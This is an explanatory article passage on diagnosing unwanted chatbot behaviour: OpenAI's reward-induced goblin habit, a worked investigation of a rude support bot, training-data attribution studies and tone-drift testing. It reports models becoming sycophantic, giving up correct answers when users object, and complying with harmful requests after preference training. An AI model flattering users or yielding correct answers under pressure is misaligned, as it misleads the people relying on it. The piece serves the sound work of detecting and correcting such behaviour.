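OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 still had the habit because its training had started before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that, as a stopgap, OpenAI used Codex's standing instructions to tell the model not to mention goblins or similar creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".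 This only suppresses the habit, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction.

OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the reward to see whether the goblins disappeared, so its causal claim rests on several consistent pieces of evidence, which are convincing together. A colder tone would be harder to investigate than mentions of goblins, because a company would have no single word to search for and count.

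### Working through one rude reply

Suppose an online shop has just retrained its bot. A customer writes, "Where's my lamp? This is the second time I've asked." The bot answers, "You have already been told. Check the tracking page." The team can test the possible causes roughly in order of cost. It runs each version of the conversation 200 times, because a model's replies vary. All the numbers here are invented:

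| Step | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the conversation unchanged | 30 rude replies | A one-off fault |
| Remove the system prompt | 28 rude replies | An instruction as a necessary cause |
| Remove the retrieved documents as well | 27 rude replies | An old ticket or article as a necessary cause |
| Give the full original input to the previous model | 1 rude reply | The input alone as a sufficient cause |
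| Search the new training data | 400 similar replies, mostly from one team | Nothing yet, but it supplies a suspect |
| Retrain without those 400 replies | 2 rude replies | The remaining data as a sufficient cause |
| Retrain without 400 random replies instead | 29 rude replies | Retraining on less data as the cure |

The replay has to use the same model version, settings and documents as the live conversation. If no rude reply appears in 200 attempts, the true rate is probably below 1.5%, which could still affect many customers. A scripted reply like Olive's would repeat word for word, and a fault caused by an update, like DPD's, would disappear on the old software. If the rudeness disappears when the customer's message is reworded neutrally, the bot is reacting to the customer's irritation.

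A plain one-line prompt makes a fairer test than no system prompt, because removing the prompt also removes any instruction to be polite. The team removes the documents and the prompt together because either alone might cause the rudeness. If the rude replies stopped at one of these steps, the team would put the material back a piece at a time to find the sentence that caused them. The model might still be part of the cause, as it may have been with Grok, so the team would also try another model.

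If the previous model were just as rude, the latest round of training would not be the cause, and the team would check older versions and finally the supplier's original model. If a search of the training data found nothing, the data could still be the cause, because a reward can make a curt phrase more common even if the phrase appears in no log. The team should therefore also give the reward model a polite and a curt version of the same answer and see which scores higher, much as OpenAI did with its creature words.

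### Finding the examples responsible

A phrase search misses examples that teach the same habit in other words. *Attribution* methods look for them by estimating how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) tested one such method on the 378,341 preference pairs used to train OLMo 2 7B, an open model. After that training, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

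Their method compares directions in the model's internal activity. Let a(r) be the average activity while the model reads reply r. For the unwanted behaviour and for each training pair, the directions are

v = a(bad reply) − a(good reply)

v_d = a(preferred reply) − a(rejected reply)

A pair's score is the cosine of the angle between v and v_d. It is 1 if training on the pair pushes the model directly towards the bad behaviour, 0 if the two are unrelated and −1 if it pushes the model directly away. In practice, v is an average over 150 prompts. For the shop's bot, the bad and good replies would be curt and polite answers to the same customers.

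Xiao and Aranguri then changed the highest-ranked pairs and retrained the model. The table gives the share of harmful replies after retraining, compared with 7.6% before. *Switching* means swapping the preferred and rejected replies.

| How they ranked the pairs | 3,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 switched | Cost of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 6.7% | 5.0% | – |
| Internal activity | 5.1% | 2.9% | 1.7% | $30 |
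| Gradients | 3.8% | 5.8% | 2.5% | $320 |
| Toxicity rated by a model | 3.5% | 3.6% | 3.7% | $500 |

Many of the top-ranked pairs had flipped labels, with a reply that complied with a harmful request marked as better than one that refused. Switching the labels worked best, but even switching labels at random helped, so not all of the improvement came from finding the right pairs. Switching also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 72.5% to about 68%. The largest reduction, to 1.2%, came when the team used a variant of the method to identify the four source models whose replies were most over-represented, then removed all of those models' pairs. A support team could likewise check whether its suspect replies come mostly from one call centre.

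When only a small amount of data was removed, asking a model which preferred replies were toxic worked better than measuring internal activity. That would be a sensible first step for a company whose chatbot is openly rude.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) used OASST1, a collection of assistant-style chats written by people, which makes its data more like a support log. About 2–3% of the chats are toxic. Fine-tuning on all the English chats raised a small model's "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100, and its score for following instructions from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples ranked safest gave an evil score of 0.8 and the same instruction-following score of 67.

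The quick method behind that result took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for a standard gradient-based method. But it sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples looked nothing like the behaviour they caused, as when training on incorrect mathematics made a model behave maliciously. A company using the method could similarly miss training examples that give wrong billing advice courteously.

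Some tracing methods look almost perfect on planted examples. In Li, Zhao and colleagues' *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), at least 98% of the 100 top-ranked examples were harmful ones that the team had planted, compared with 43–56% for the best older method. However, the planted examples were chosen to produce one clear behaviour and made the models comply with almost every harmful test request. A few hundred slightly impatient replies would be much harder to find.

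Sometimes no small set of training examples is responsible for a behaviour. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often OLMo 3 7B gave up a correct answer when a user raised an objection such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." By comparing saved versions of the model, they found that the rate rose from 12% to 32% during the direct preference optimisation stage of training. Yet they found no overt examples of such agreement in the data, and removing the 60,000 pairs that Xiao and Aranguri's method ranked highest did not help.

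The behaviour came from a difference between the models that wrote the replies. In half the data, a large model had written every preferred reply and a small one every rejected reply, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in. Training on those pairs alone produced a 35% rate of giving in, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed. A company that always prefers its newest bot's replies to its old bot's could pass on a similar behaviour, even though each pair would look harmless to a reviewer.

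Attribution is even less reliable for reinforcement learning. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) rewarded a small model for answering one nonsense word with another, so the responsible replies were known. In two of three training runs, ranking training steps by gradient size alone identified the responsible steps at least as well as methods that targeted the behaviour. Much of those methods' apparent success therefore came from detecting which steps had changed the model most. When Nautiyal tried to identify individual replies, a fresh sample from the same model could reverse the result.

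Retraining gave a much clearer result. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the rewarded replies reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of random replies changed nothing. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, also tests them by removing the top-ranked examples and retraining. Retraining matters because several studies have found that estimated influence can correspond only weakly to what happens after removal, as *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes. An attribution score can therefore justify running the last step of the shop's investigation, but it can't replace that step.

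### What support agents can catch

Experienced agents may notice a problem before anyone has to trace it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe a system at Airbnb in which a model drafts replies and a human agent answers the customer. The agent sees two drafts and marks four things:

- which draft is better, and by how much
- whether they would use it, and why
- whether the documents behind it were relevant
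- what information was missing

A human reviewer and a model then compare these marks with what the agent sent. For example, if an agent rejects a draft for its formatting and then uses the same formatting, the reviewers record a conflict. Filters removed 34.5% of the examples before they reached the model that writes replies. Airbnb trains that model on the remaining preferences, with equal parts old and new data. It uses the marks on documents to retrain its search system. Updates now take weeks instead of three months.

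The pilot involved 40 agents and more than 5,000 cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, helpfulness rose from 0.658 to 0.713, and the correctness of replies from 0.851 to 0.882. The share of relevant documents among the top eight search results rose from 35.7% to 41.0%, and agents adopted 4.5% more of the drafts. Marks collected separately from live work had already raised helpfulness to 0.691, so live marking accounts for less than half of the total gain in helpfulness. The helpfulness score comes from models designed to predict what agents prefer.

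Agents do not always use the drafts they prefer. When Zhao and colleagues trained on clear preferences alone, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766 but citations became less accurate. When they also required that the agent had used the draft, helpfulness was 0.718 and citations were more accurate than at the start.

An agent would almost certainly stop an openly rude draft, but a slow change of tone would be harder to catch, because none of the pilot's measures covers tone and the agents only compare two current drafts. If both are slightly colder than last year's, the agent still picks one of them. Agents might also get used to the change, or prefer brisk drafts because they are brisk themselves. Counting how often their written reasons mention tone could give a warning. Occasionally slipping in a draft from a much older model would be a better check, since the agents would then be comparing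 the new tone with the old one.

### Testing tone before release

Companies can make the same comparison automatically. *Feedback Forensics*, a toolkit by Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, shows a judge model two replies to the same prompt and asks which is, say, more polite. It summarises the answers as

strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picks one reply over the other. κ measures how consistently the judge picks the new model's reply, beyond the 50% expected by chance. Suppose the judge finds one reply curter in half of the pairs, and that reply is the new model's in 70% of those. Then κ is (0.7 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.4, and the strength is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A strength of 0 means there is no consistent difference.

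Findeis and colleagues compared successive Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models with one fixed reference, GPT-4o, on 500 prompts. Over about a year, ChatGPT's personality was less stable than Claude's or Gemini's. A fixed reference is important for detecting slow changes. If each of ten versions is only a little colder than the one before, every release might pass a comparison with its predecessor, even though the tenth would clearly fail a comparison with the first.

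Developers can also use the toolkit to examine ratings before training on them. In a sample of 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' replies, voters favoured structured formatting (0.17) and longer answers (0.16) and disfavoured concise ones (−0.09). These are correlations, so they don't show that voters cared about length itself. Still, a company that found its customers gave higher ratings to replies with apologies would know to check whether the next version apologised more.

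A list of traits only covers what somebody thought to include, and few people would have included goblins. Other methods look for any difference between two versions of a model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that two such methods found undocumented changes between releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The stable version was more conversational, while the preview used tables in 13.9% of replies, up from 0.7%. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models assign to each possible next word, which can reveal a change before it shows in their replies. This might have flagged "goblin" early, but someone would still have had to decide that it mattered. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o even though its testers had noticed that it felt slightly off.
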